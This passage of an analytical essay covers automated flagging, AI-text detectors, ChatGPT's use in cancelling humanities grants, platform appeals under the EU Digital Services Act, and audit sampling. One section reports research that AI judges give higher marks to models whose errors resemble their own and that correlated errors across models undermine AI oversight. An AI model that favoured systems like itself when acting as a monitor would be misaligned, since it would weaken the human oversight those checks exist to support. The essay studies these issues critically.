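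The leading commercial detectors do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT and found very low false-positive rates for the label "AI". Pangram's rate was much higher when the label "mixed" was also counted. Rates were higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several. With a 1% rate and independent errors, someone who submits four essays would have a 3.9% chance of at least one false flag. But one person's essays share a style, so fewer applicants would be falsely flagged, and those applicants would be flagged repeatedly. A second flag from the same detector is therefore weak evidence that the first was correct.

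Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the company estimates its false-positive rate at about one in 10,000. According to The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*, a University of Chicago paper found almost no false positives among some 3,000 sample texts, while another test found that Pangram missed about one AI text in 70. The Chicago result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to confirm the company's figure. A detector that wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 3,000.

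Nobody has measured AI detectors' false positive rate for every kind of writer. For example, the evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI was still anecdotal when *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* examined the question.

### What a flag proves

The base-rate arithmetic for benefit claims also applies to essays. The table shows what share of flagged texts would be human-written if a detector caught 69 of every 70 AI-written texts.

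| Share of texts that are AI-written | False-positive rate 0.01% | 1% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 33% | 93% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 8% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 1% | 20% |

A flag is strong evidence of AI text, even when few people use AI, if the detector's false positive rate is as low as Pangram estimates. If the rate is as high as Fast-DetectGPT's on academic manuscripts, a flag is weak evidence unless AI use is common.

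CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* cautions that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed, and does not show that anyone broke a rule. If the rules permitted four-fifths of the AI use in assignments, only about one flag in five would identify misconduct, even with a perfect detector. Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* acknowledges that its detector flags students who wrote their own papers and then used AI heavily to "clean up" the text. Such a flag is accurate about the text, but whether the student cheated depends on the course rules.

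### How accused students and writers have responded

In 2024 Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct, about 90% of them involving AI. Bergin (2025), reporting for ABC News in Australia, found that many of the accused students had done nothing wrong. The university relied on Turnitin's detector, although Turnitin warned that the score should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

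Madeleine, a nursing student, received an email headed "Academic Integrity Concern" while she was on her final placement and applying for jobs. Y94 (2025) reports that such investigations could last six months, during which the student's transcript read "results withheld". A paramedic student quoted in Futurism's *Witch Hunt* learned that the detector had marked 84% of an essay as AI-written.

The university put the burden of proof on the students. According to NDTV, its case depended on a single AI-generated report, and many students heard of the accusation only at the end of the semester. Dataconomy describes emails in which staff asked students for their handwritten and typed notes and their complete internet search histories. The paramedic student objected that the university was not the police and had no search warrant, but said students complied because they would otherwise have to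 repeat a unit.

A search history can't prove that a student didn't use AI, because they could have used another device. It also reveals a great deal about their private life. Dated drafts would be better evidence and less intrusive, though they help only students who kept them.

Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor at ACU, called the reported totals "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. If the total was 6,000, that would be about 1,500 dismissals. The other three-quarters were not necessarily guilty, since some students may have had no drafts to show or may have given up. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

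Professional writers have tried to contest AI-detection results by testing the detector. When a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI, the detector Pangram rated the disputed passage 100% AI-written, and deBoer got the same result himself. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, he says that no AI wrote or edited anything he publishes, and that he could easily get Pangram to produce contradictory results.

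A scientific paper by Pangram had identified three Wall Street Journal opinion pieces as AI-generated. Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* reports that the journalist James Taranto ran them through Pangram's website again. The website rated the first 100% human, the second 44% AI and the third 100% AI, and the results in the researchers' database differed from the website's on all three. The first piece's writer said he used ChatGPT only to check grammar, and the second's denied using AI at all.

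Inconsistent results are a good reason not to rely on a score, but they don't show who wrote the text. Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that writers who say editors falsely accused them are left guessing what triggered the result.

### Screening visa holders' posts

The US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which began in early 2025, looks for visa holders whose speech the government considers hostile or supportive of terrorism, and cancels their visas. Three unions are suing to stop the wider surveillance of noncitizens' speech. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the programme includes "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. The phrase comes from an Axios report, and no court has yet made a finding on the allegation. The Intercept (2025) reported that the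 exact tools were unknown, so outsiders can't say what the software looks for or how often it is wrong.

According to the complaint, consular officers must check the social media of everyone applying for a student or exchange visa and, since December 2025, of applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas. Training material for green card officers, which the complaint quotes from The New York Times, gives examples of posts that should count heavily against an applicant, including a map of Israel with the country's name crossed out and replaced by "Palestine". Such a map could express a wish to destroy Israel, support for a single shared state or anger about a war, and the image alone doesn't show which.

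The best evidence about how officials chose their targets comes from a different lawsuit, brought by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association. The July 2025 trial revealed, as Good Morning America reported, that the government had looked into more than 5,000 people named on Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that profiles critics of Israel. About ten analysts compiled over 100 reports on protesters, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Limits Government Actions Against Students, Scholars in Free Speech Case*. Agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a student at Tufts University, based on an opinion piece she had co-written in the student newspaper. People using a partisan list did at least this part of the screening.

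Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the arrests and deportations violated the First Amendment. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary, he found that officials had a policy of punishing pro-Palestinian protest to discourage it. Young did not need to decide whether officials had interpreted each text correctly, because the First Amendment protected the speech even as they interpreted it.

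Other results have varied. In July 2026, Judge James Boasberg blocked a policy aimed at foreign researchers who study disinformation (Raymond, 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). But a judge dismissed a suit against the social media checks on student visa applicants, according to Inside Higher Ed. The unions' case was still at an early stage in May 2026, when Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* (2026) listed filings on whether the unions had the right to sue. The State Department has said it will keep revoking the visas of people it describes as a danger to citizens.

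### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The grant cancellations are much better documented, because a court forced the government to hand over its files. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) describes how officials chose which grants to cancel.

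NEH staff had already rated each grant for its connection to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), which the new administration opposed. Justin Fox, an employee of the cost-cutting office DOGE, then pasted a short description of each grant that staff had marked as unconnected into ChatGPT. His prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the applications.

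Asked whether each project related to DEI "at all", ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how plastics companies influenced city building codes. Its explanation mentioned only plastics and waste before ending with the tag "#DEI". It also answered yes for studies of ancient writings attributed to Moses, China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and American women in Paris. A plan to digitise African-American newspapers counted because it preserved "underrepresented voices". The plastics answer is wrong. The newspaper answer is arguably correct because the prompt said "at all", but it treats a subject of study as a political position. JURIST's *US federal judge issues injunction halting Trump administration's cancellation of NEH grants* mentions a cancelled book on the Ku Klux Klan, which officials had also tied to DEI.

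McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons because the repeated question implied that Fox wanted them. This is plausible but untested. Someone could test it by giving the same descriptions to the same model with a neutral question and a definition of DEI.

The one senior official who objected, NEH acting chairman Michael McDonald, had no power to correct the errors and did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He asked DOGE to spare any grant whose explanation showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request, so grants apparently had little protection even when ChatGPT found no DEI component. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

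DOGE staff sent the letters to grant holders under McDonald's name, without the ChatGPT explanations. In one version, they told every recipient that the grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that the usual notification process was impossible. A historian of plastics could not learn from this letter that there was a mistake to correct. Even in court, the government at first produced only 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

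On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She concluded that using AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor leaves the government free to act as it chooses, WCPO reported. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters, according to LCW, a law firm.

### Who has to prove what

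| Setting | What the institution relied on | What the person had to do |
|---|---|---|
| ACU in 2024 | A detector's report, by the students' account | Show that they had not used AI |
| University of Melbourne's written rule | A detector's report and other evidence | Answer that evidence |
| Visa revocation | Officials' judgment, with no fixed standard of proof | Challenge the loss afterwards |
| Humanities grants | Short descriptions, keywords and ChatGPT's answers | Sue the government |

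In most of these settings, the person had to prove a negative or had no hearing before the penalty. Young went furthest in shifting the burden to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for 'Breathtaking' Free Speech Plot* reports that he planned to presume retaliation if the government changed the immigration status of a noncitizen who belonged to one of the plaintiff associations when they sued. The government would then have to produce evidence of a proper reason. This protection is strong, but it came after a two-week trial and covers only those members.

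Even the normal civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", gives limited protection against a statistical flag. If 10% of essays are AI-written and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, 92% of flags are correct. The flag alone would therefore meet that standard against every flagged student, including the 8% of them who wrote their own essays.

### Whether to require corroboration

The University of Melbourne tells staff that Turnitin's report "alone is not a sufficient basis" for an allegation. The argument for this rule is that requiring a second, independent piece of evidence prevents most false accusations and gives the accused person something specific to answer. The student magazine Farrago found that the distinction between a flag and evidence is often unclear in practice.

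Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-written. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags 986 of those and 90 of the 9,000 that students wrote themselves. The university then interviews each flagged student and penalises those who can't explain their essay. If 60% of the flagged students who used AI and 5% of those who didn't fail to explain their work, the university penalises 592 students correctly and four or five wrongly. It clears about 85 honest students, but also 394 who used AI.

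Institutions can fairly object to that second number. MacroBusiness' *Australian universities face fresh international student cheating allegations* (2026), an opinionated blog post, cites a report in The Australian that academic integrity is collapsing as universities give up on detection. The objection is stronger when detectors are more accurate. A detector with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about one of the 9,000 honest essays, so the interviews would spare roughly one student and still let off 394 others.

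Even a very accurate detector can't show whether the course allowed the AI use, so someone has to check the rules and ask the student. Interviews are also practical. Half-hour interviews for all of ACU's roughly 5,400 AI cases would have taken about 2,700 hours, less than two staff work in a year. If the university still has doubts after the interview, it can set a supervised test, which burdens honest students but is much less damaging than a misconduct finding.

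The second piece of evidence has to be independent of the first. In *Writing Under Surveillance*, Muhlbauer describes an instructor at LaGuardia Community College who suspected a student because the paper was too polished and didn't match the student's spoken English. The student had revised it with Grammarly, a writing assistant. A detector may react to the same polish, so its agreement with the instructor would add little evidence.

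Corroboration is easier to defend when the penalty is deportation, because the harm of an error is much greater. Corroboration can establish what a post meant, but not whether the government may punish someone for it. If Fox had read the full applications, he would probably have seen that the plastics project had nothing to do with DEI. He could still have cancelled the newspaper project, because his question was broad enough to include it.

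## Appeals and the people or systems that decide them

A university can interview every student its detector flags, but institutions that judge millions of people usually review a decision only when someone asks. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes Lyons and colleagues' model of this process. The system makes a decision, and the institution notifies the person, explains the decision and says how to contest it. The person then objects, which triggers a review. In practice there is one more stage, in which someone applies the result.

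### Where people drop out

Some people never learn that they were judged. A platform may show a post to fewer readers without giving the person who wrote it any sign. Others learn of the judgment but can't tell whether an appeal is worth the trouble, since they don't know which rule they supposedly broke. Those who do appeal may find that the form has no room for their evidence, or that the reviewer looks only at the information the software used.

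Nobody has counted the losses at every stage of a real mass screening, but the imaginary agency with ten million people shows how quickly they can add up. Suppose that 5% of the people it wrongly flagged and 1% of those it rightly flagged appeal, and that its reviewers reverse 60% of the wrong flags they see and 5% of the right ones.

| | Wrongly flagged | Rightly flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
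| Flagged | 99,000 | 95,000 | 194,000 |
| Appealed | 4,950 | 950 | 5,900 |
| Reversed | 2,970 | 48 | 3,018 |

The agency reverses about 3,000 flags, or 1.6% of the total, although 51% of all flags were wrong. Of the 96,030 innocent people who remain flagged, 1,980 appealed and lost, and the other 94,050 never appealed. Perfect reviewers would therefore clear 1,980 more people, while doubling the share of innocent people who appeal would clear 2,970 more, even with the same reviewers.

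### Why the overturn rate is not an error rate

The agency's overturn rate, the share of appealed judgments that it reverses, is 3,018 out of 5,900, or 51%. This happens to equal the share of flags that were wrong, but the match is a coincidence. If *w* is the share of flags that are wrong, *a₁* and *a₀* are the appeal rates of wrongly and rightly flagged people, and *r₁* and *r₀* are the shares of their appeals that succeed, then

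*overturn rate = [w a₁ r₁ + (1 − w) a₀ r₀] / [w a₁ + (1 − w) a₀]*

The agency can observe the overturn rate and the number of appeals, but none of the five quantities on the right. Changing the appeal process shifts the overturn rate substantially, even if the flags stay the same.

| Appeal process | Appeals | Overturn rate | Innocent people cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5,900 | 51% | 2,970 |
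| Reviewers reverse only 20% of wrong flags | 5,900 | 18% | 990 |
| Reviewers reverse 90% of wrong flags | 5,900 | 76% | 4,455 |
| Appealing is so easy that 30% of both groups do it | 58,200 | 33% | 17,820 |

Half of all flags are wrong in every row. Making appeals easy lowers the overturn rate from 51% to 33% but clears six times as many innocent people, so an institution that treated a low overturn rate as a sign of accuracy could wrongly conclude that its flags had become more accurate. To estimate *w*, it would have to check a random sample of flagged people, including those who never appealed.

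### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Online platforms provide the best figures on appeals, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to handle complaints and publish the results. A platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. It must cover the facts, the rule or law the platform applied, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

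The user then has at least six months to file a free complaint with the platform, which must reverse the decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong. Article 20(6) bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. People who reported someone else's post can also complain if the platform left it up.

Platforms also send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. Trujillo and colleagues found faults in the reporting of all eight platforms they studied. X, for instance, took a median of 31 days to submit a record. Because the records don't identify users or posts, an author cannot look up her own case there and has to rely on the notice she received.

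The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had by then appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. Maynard's personal blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest services' official reports for the second half of 2025. These services decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decisions, wholly or in part, in 39.1% of them. Google Search logged another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

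The 45.3 million complaints equal about 7% of the 630 million decisions that the eight social platforms made in the same months. Users probably contested a smaller share of those decisions, because the complaints also cover marketplaces and reports that platforms rejected.

| Service | Share of decided complaints reversed |
|---|---|
| SHEIN | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 67.1% |
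| TikTok | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 9.6% |

The tenfold difference between SHEIN's and YouTube's reversal rates is not a reliable measure of their relative accuracy. A seller who supplies a missing safety certificate may get a listing back even though the removal was correct. YouTube may receive many hopeless complaints, or its reviewers may rarely disagree with the first decision. The DSA lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who keep filing clearly unfounded ones, and YouTube accounted for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million times that platforms did so. This may spare reviewers many baseless complaints, but it could also shut out someone with a good case.

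TikTok's reported accuracy of 97.6% implies about four million wrong flags, but it reversed about seven million decisions after complaints in the same half-year. Both counts can be true because they cover different sets of decisions, but the accuracy figure doesn't cover all the decisions users complain about.

### Outside dispute bodies

A user who loses a complaint, or doesn't want to rely on the platform, can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. Eleven such bodies now exist, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All are free for users, and the platform pays the fees regardless of who wins. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but don't have to follow the rulings.

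Few people take their disputes to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints decided internally. The outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided, but the way such figures arise makes this rate less damning than it looks.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Users won 88% of all cases, including these defaults, and 59% of the cases where reviewers saw the content. Nearly three-quarters of those reviewed cases were about other people's posts.

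| What the user disputed | Cases in which reviewers saw the content | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of their own content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspension of their account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Someone else's content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The 52% figure is the most useful one for people whose own posts a platform misjudged, though it covers only cases that the user chose to pursue and for which the platform chose to hand over the content. In one of these cases, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's nude photograph even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. The centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture about three months after the complaint.

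Suspended users fared much worse. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions, but platforms supplied the content in under 3% of them. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, and others sent the short biography from the user's profile. A default ruling in the user's favour doesn't reopen the account, and the centre hears every week from people who won by default and are still locked out.

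Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that complainants at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, ultimately got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and 53% of those against LinkedIn, but in under 7% of those against Meta's platforms. Two of the article's writers work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth, though the low success rate against Meta does little to promote it.

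A laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec helped inspire these bodies. In a game that imitated content moderation, platforms judged posts more accurately when users could take disputes to an outside reviewer. The reviewer's rulings were binding, and users paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. Legislators dropped the requirement that rulings be binding, and competition between the bodies has since driven fees to zero. Sullivan and colleagues, writing for an industry partnership of platforms, argue that the free system rewards quantity over quality.

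A small fee would affect some users much more than others. If *p* is the chance of winning, *q* the chance that the platform applies a favourable ruling, *V* the value of getting the post or account back and *F* the fee, then appealing pays only if *pqV > (1 − p)F*. With a €10 fee and a platform that always complies, someone who values a deleted post at €5 should appeal only if her chance of winning is above two-thirds, while someone with an account worth €1,000 should appeal if it is above 1%. If the platform applies only one favourable ruling in ten, these thresholds rise to about 95% and 9%. A fee would therefore filter out trivial disputes quite well, but charging people for rulings that platforms ignore is hard to justify.

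An external study for the European Commission, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, describes five problem areas: fees, which decisions qualify, how platforms share case files, how they tell users that dispute settlement bodies exist, and whether they apply the rulings.

### Meta's account bans

In the summer of 2025, people in several countries lost their Facebook and Instagram accounts, often without a clear reason. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and other news outlets, describes the case of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician. After she posted a video of herself with her daughter, Meta disabled the account she used for her business for supposed child sexual exploitation. She appealed within minutes and lost. Meta apologised and restored the account only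 after ABC News contacted the company.

In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would decide more bans and removals, and some months later it cut thousands of jobs, including moderator jobs, according to ifeng's summary of a New York Times report. Also in March, Meta accused Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, of fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal, told her it would permanently delete her information, and refused any further review.

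The Canadian Press reported another ban that September. Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts, and could reach only chatbots. CBC News reported that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal. She then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she thought included human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket. Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her account. A large part of her complaint is that nobody outside Meta knows why it banned her, or can therefore say that the ban was a mistake.

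Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a ban is often through more AI. Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of the company's decisions, has "due process concerns" about the bans.

Meta replies that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and find 10% more violations. It also says that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the New York Times asked about. The accuracy claim may well be true, since tired moderators make many mistakes. But it concerns first decisions, and a system can improve on those while still giving wrongly banned people no way to get their accounts back.

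Meta's error figures measure different things. In January 2025 an executive estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. Meta has since said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. Both figures can be right. If a platform removes 1% of posts and a tenth of those removals are mistakes, it wrongly removes 0.1% of all posts. Only the first figure is useful to someone whose post was removed, because it estimates the chance that a removal was a mistake.

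The European Commission objected in October 2025 to Meta's complaint process, partly because users couldn't attach documents, for example to prove that they owned a page. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's promised changes binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. Users who appeal will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

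That removes one barrier, but perhaps not the main one. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), quotes Martha Dimitratou of the campaign group Repro Uncensored, which documented more than 700 reports across Europe this year. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the attached evidence and how much of that review will be automated. Dimitratou also wants the Commission to press for deadlines on lifting wrongful bans.

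### Reviewers who have seen the machine's verdict

Article 20(6) of the DSA bans fully automated decisions on complaints. Like the GDPR's right to human intervention, it is based on the assumption that a person will catch what the software missed. A parliamentary question from January 2026, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (European Parliament, 2026), asked the Commission how it enforces the ban. Even when a platform complies, human review may achieve little if reviewers rely too heavily on the original decision.

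The clearest experiments come from medicine. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, showing them the original images alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 45% among the most experienced.

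De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found more encouraging results among child welfare staff in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused the software to show wrong risk scores for some families. The staff were more likely to override a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them of the fault. They had other information about the family, which probably helped them notice that the score didn't fit.

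Hiding the AI's verdict at first can make reviewers more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded their own reading first agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong.

None of these experiments tested appeals, and a reviewer who knows that someone has complained may be more suspicious of the software. Even so, it would be sensible for reviewers to read the person's evidence and write down a provisional view before they see the flag. A large company could manage the work. At two minutes each, TikTok's 15.4 million complaints would take about 510,000 hours, or about 640 full-time staff for half a year.

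### AI systems that check other AI systems

A second AI system can review every flag before anyone appeals, which would help the 94,050 innocent people who never complained to the imaginary agency. If the second system also wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, and its errors were independent of the first system's, only 990 of the 99,000 wrong flags would remain. If it repeated half of the first system's errors, 49,500 would remain.

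Current evidence suggests that different models' errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

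Both studies used models that are now old and tested them on questions with known answers. Their results don't show how often two moderation systems would wrongly ban the same person, and Meta hasn't published that figure. A platform could measure it by running both systems on a few thousand cases that careful human reviewers had already settled.

An appeal may benefit more from new information than from a new model. A second system that reads only the same post can make the same mistake as the first, such as taking a quotation for an endorsement. If it also reads the user's explanation and the rest of the thread, it may do better than a hurried moderator who reads neither. An AI reviewer that can see the evidence and restore the account could be an improvement on a chatbot that can do neither, although under Article 20(6) it could not make the final decision on a complaint.

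### Four designs for a right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) ask what such a right should contain and classify the possibilities by two distinctions. The first is between a contestation rule, which fixes details in advance, such as what the notice must include and how long each side has to act, and a contestation standard, which grants the right but leaves the details to whoever applies it later. The second is whether the right is purely procedural or also specifies the substantive grounds on which a person is entitled to win. They illustrate the four combinations with existing laws.

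| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and grounds for winning |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | US copyright law's takedown system for online content | Fair Credit Billing Act, for disputed card charges in the US |
| Standard | GDPR right to contest automated decisions | EU "right to be forgotten" |

The Fair Credit Billing Act lists what counts as a billing error and gives a cardholder 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and the customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions contains none of these details. This lets it adapt to systems that nobody foresaw, but it also leaves companies to design their own procedures, and they have a strong incentive to make them short and cheap.

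The DSA's complaint system is closest to the copyright system in the top left. It sets out the steps in some detail, but whether a user wins depends mostly on rules the platform wrote for itself. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law. The billing model seems the best of the four for judgments that cut off someone's income, chiefly because payments continue until someone has looked at the evidence. Parents whose Child Benefit HMRC suspended had to manage without it while they gathered their evidence.

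Kaminski and Urban favour an individual right in the United States, alongside regulation of whole systems. They draw on due process, the long-standing principle that people should get notice and a hearing before they lose something important.

### Are individual appeals worth having?

Critics object that appeals put the burden on the person who was misjudged, who has to notice the institution's mistake, gather evidence and wait. People also differ in how well they can do this. Pursuit (2021) reports that respondents to an Australian government consultation raised this objection about AI decisions in general, and that some doubted human review could ever keep up with the number of cases.

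Suppose the 99,000 wrongly flagged people fall into two equal groups. People in one group are confident with forms and appeal 9% of the time, while people in the other appeal 1% of the time. The average appeal rate is still 5%. The reviewers treat everyone who appeals alike, but the confident group gets 2,673 of the 2,970 corrections, or 90%, even though it includes only half of the people who need one.

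Well-connected people may not need to use the appeals process at all. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for the way elites get human attention while everyone else gets automation. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on the Brazilian president's campaign, an American protest coalition and a candidate for the US Senate. Ault, by contrast, was still looking for a human to talk to when the press found her.

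Defenders reply that appeals bring in facts that no other check can supply. An auditor who saw only HMRC's file on the mother from Belfast might well have confirmed the flag, because only she could say that she had come home through Dublin. Complaints can also expose a fault that affects many other people, such as HMRC's missing payroll check.

The other defence concerns respect. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that accuracy alone doesn't give an institution the right to decide. People accept even unfavourable decisions more readily if they get reasons they can follow, a chance to speak and a credible second look. On this view, even someone the system flagged correctly is owed a hearing, an obligation that counting corrected errors would miss.

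Research on courts and the police supports this argument well, but it may not apply to platforms. Vaccaro and colleagues (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, showed people an automated decision to suspend an account and gave them different ways to appeal. None of the designs made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to attack automated moderation itself. People probably respect an appeal form only if they believe that someone will read it and can act on it.

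The critics are right that appeals cannot keep a mass system accurate, but most of their objections apply to appeals that are hard to make. The imaginary agency could print a reply slip on every notice and treat any answer as an appeal. If 30% of flagged people replied, ten-minute reviews would occupy about six staff for a year. The reviews would clear 17,820 innocent people and 1,425 correctly flagged ones.

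## Audit sampling for errors nobody appeals

Even if the imaginary agency put a reply slip on every notice and 30% of flagged people used it, about 81,000 innocent people would stay flagged. The agency couldn't tell from the appeals how many there were, because the overturn rate depends on who appeals. It could estimate the number with an audit sample, by picking flags at random and having people check each one carefully. The share found to be wrong is an estimate of the share wrong among all flags.

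### Estimating the error rate from 400 flags

If checkers find *k* wrong flags among *n* chosen at random, the estimated error rate is *p̂ = k/n*, and the margin of error is

*1.96 × √[ p̂(1 − p̂) / n ]*

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate.

Suppose the agency checks 400 of its 194,000 flags and finds 204 wrong. The estimated error rate is 51%, give or take 4.9 points, so roughly 89,000 to 108,000 people were wrongly flagged. (The true number is 99,000.) At ten minutes a case, the check takes 67 hours, less than two weeks' work for one person.

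The total number of flags doesn't appear in the formula. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, 400 checks are about as informative for ten million flags as for 194,000. Precision is expensive, though, because halving the margin takes four times as many checks. To plan a sample for a margin *m*, the agency guesses the error rate *p* and calculates

*n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²*

With a guess of 50%, a five-point margin needs 385 checks and a one-point margin needs 9,604.

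The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits, checks a sample of its decisions for accuracy each month. It wants a margin of error of five percentage points and assumes that 90% of decisions under its older procedure are accurate, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda 2023), testimony from Congress's audit office. With those figures, the sample-size formula gives 138 cases, and the Board checks about 137.

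### What a clean sample proves

A system can make errors even if an audit sample contains none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is 4.9%. A clean sample of 300 therefore rules out an error rate of 1% at the 95% confidence level, but not a slightly lower one. In general, a clean sample of *n* cases rules out error rates above about 3/*n* at that level.

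| Cases checked, all correct | Highest error rate still possible (rounded) | People misjudged in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

A random sample of 300 judgments from all those the imaginary agency made would contain about three errors on average, while a random sample of 400 from its flags alone would show that about half the flags were wrong. Readers of an audit result therefore need to know which judgments the auditors sampled from.

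### Separate samples for separate groups

Checking only the cases a model flags can also mislead. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied a language model that had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The model almost never called an office job remote, so a check of the postings it labelled remote would have found few errors. But it had missed 55% of the remote jobs.

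These are postings, not people, but the same thing could happen in hiring. The people wronged by a fraud screen are among those it flags, but when a tool flags applicants worth interviewing, the people wronged are among those it doesn't flag, so auditors need to sample both groups. The unflagged group usually takes more work. The imaginary agency misses 5,000 cases among 9.8 million cleared people, and a random sample of 400 cleared people would most likely include none of those cases.

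Small groups need their own samples too. HMRC's Child Benefit exercise included 826 enquiries in Northern Ireland, and 90% of those claimants were eligible. If all 826 were among the exercise's roughly 23,700 closed cases, a random sample of 400 closed cases would have included about 14 of them, too few for a reliable estimate.

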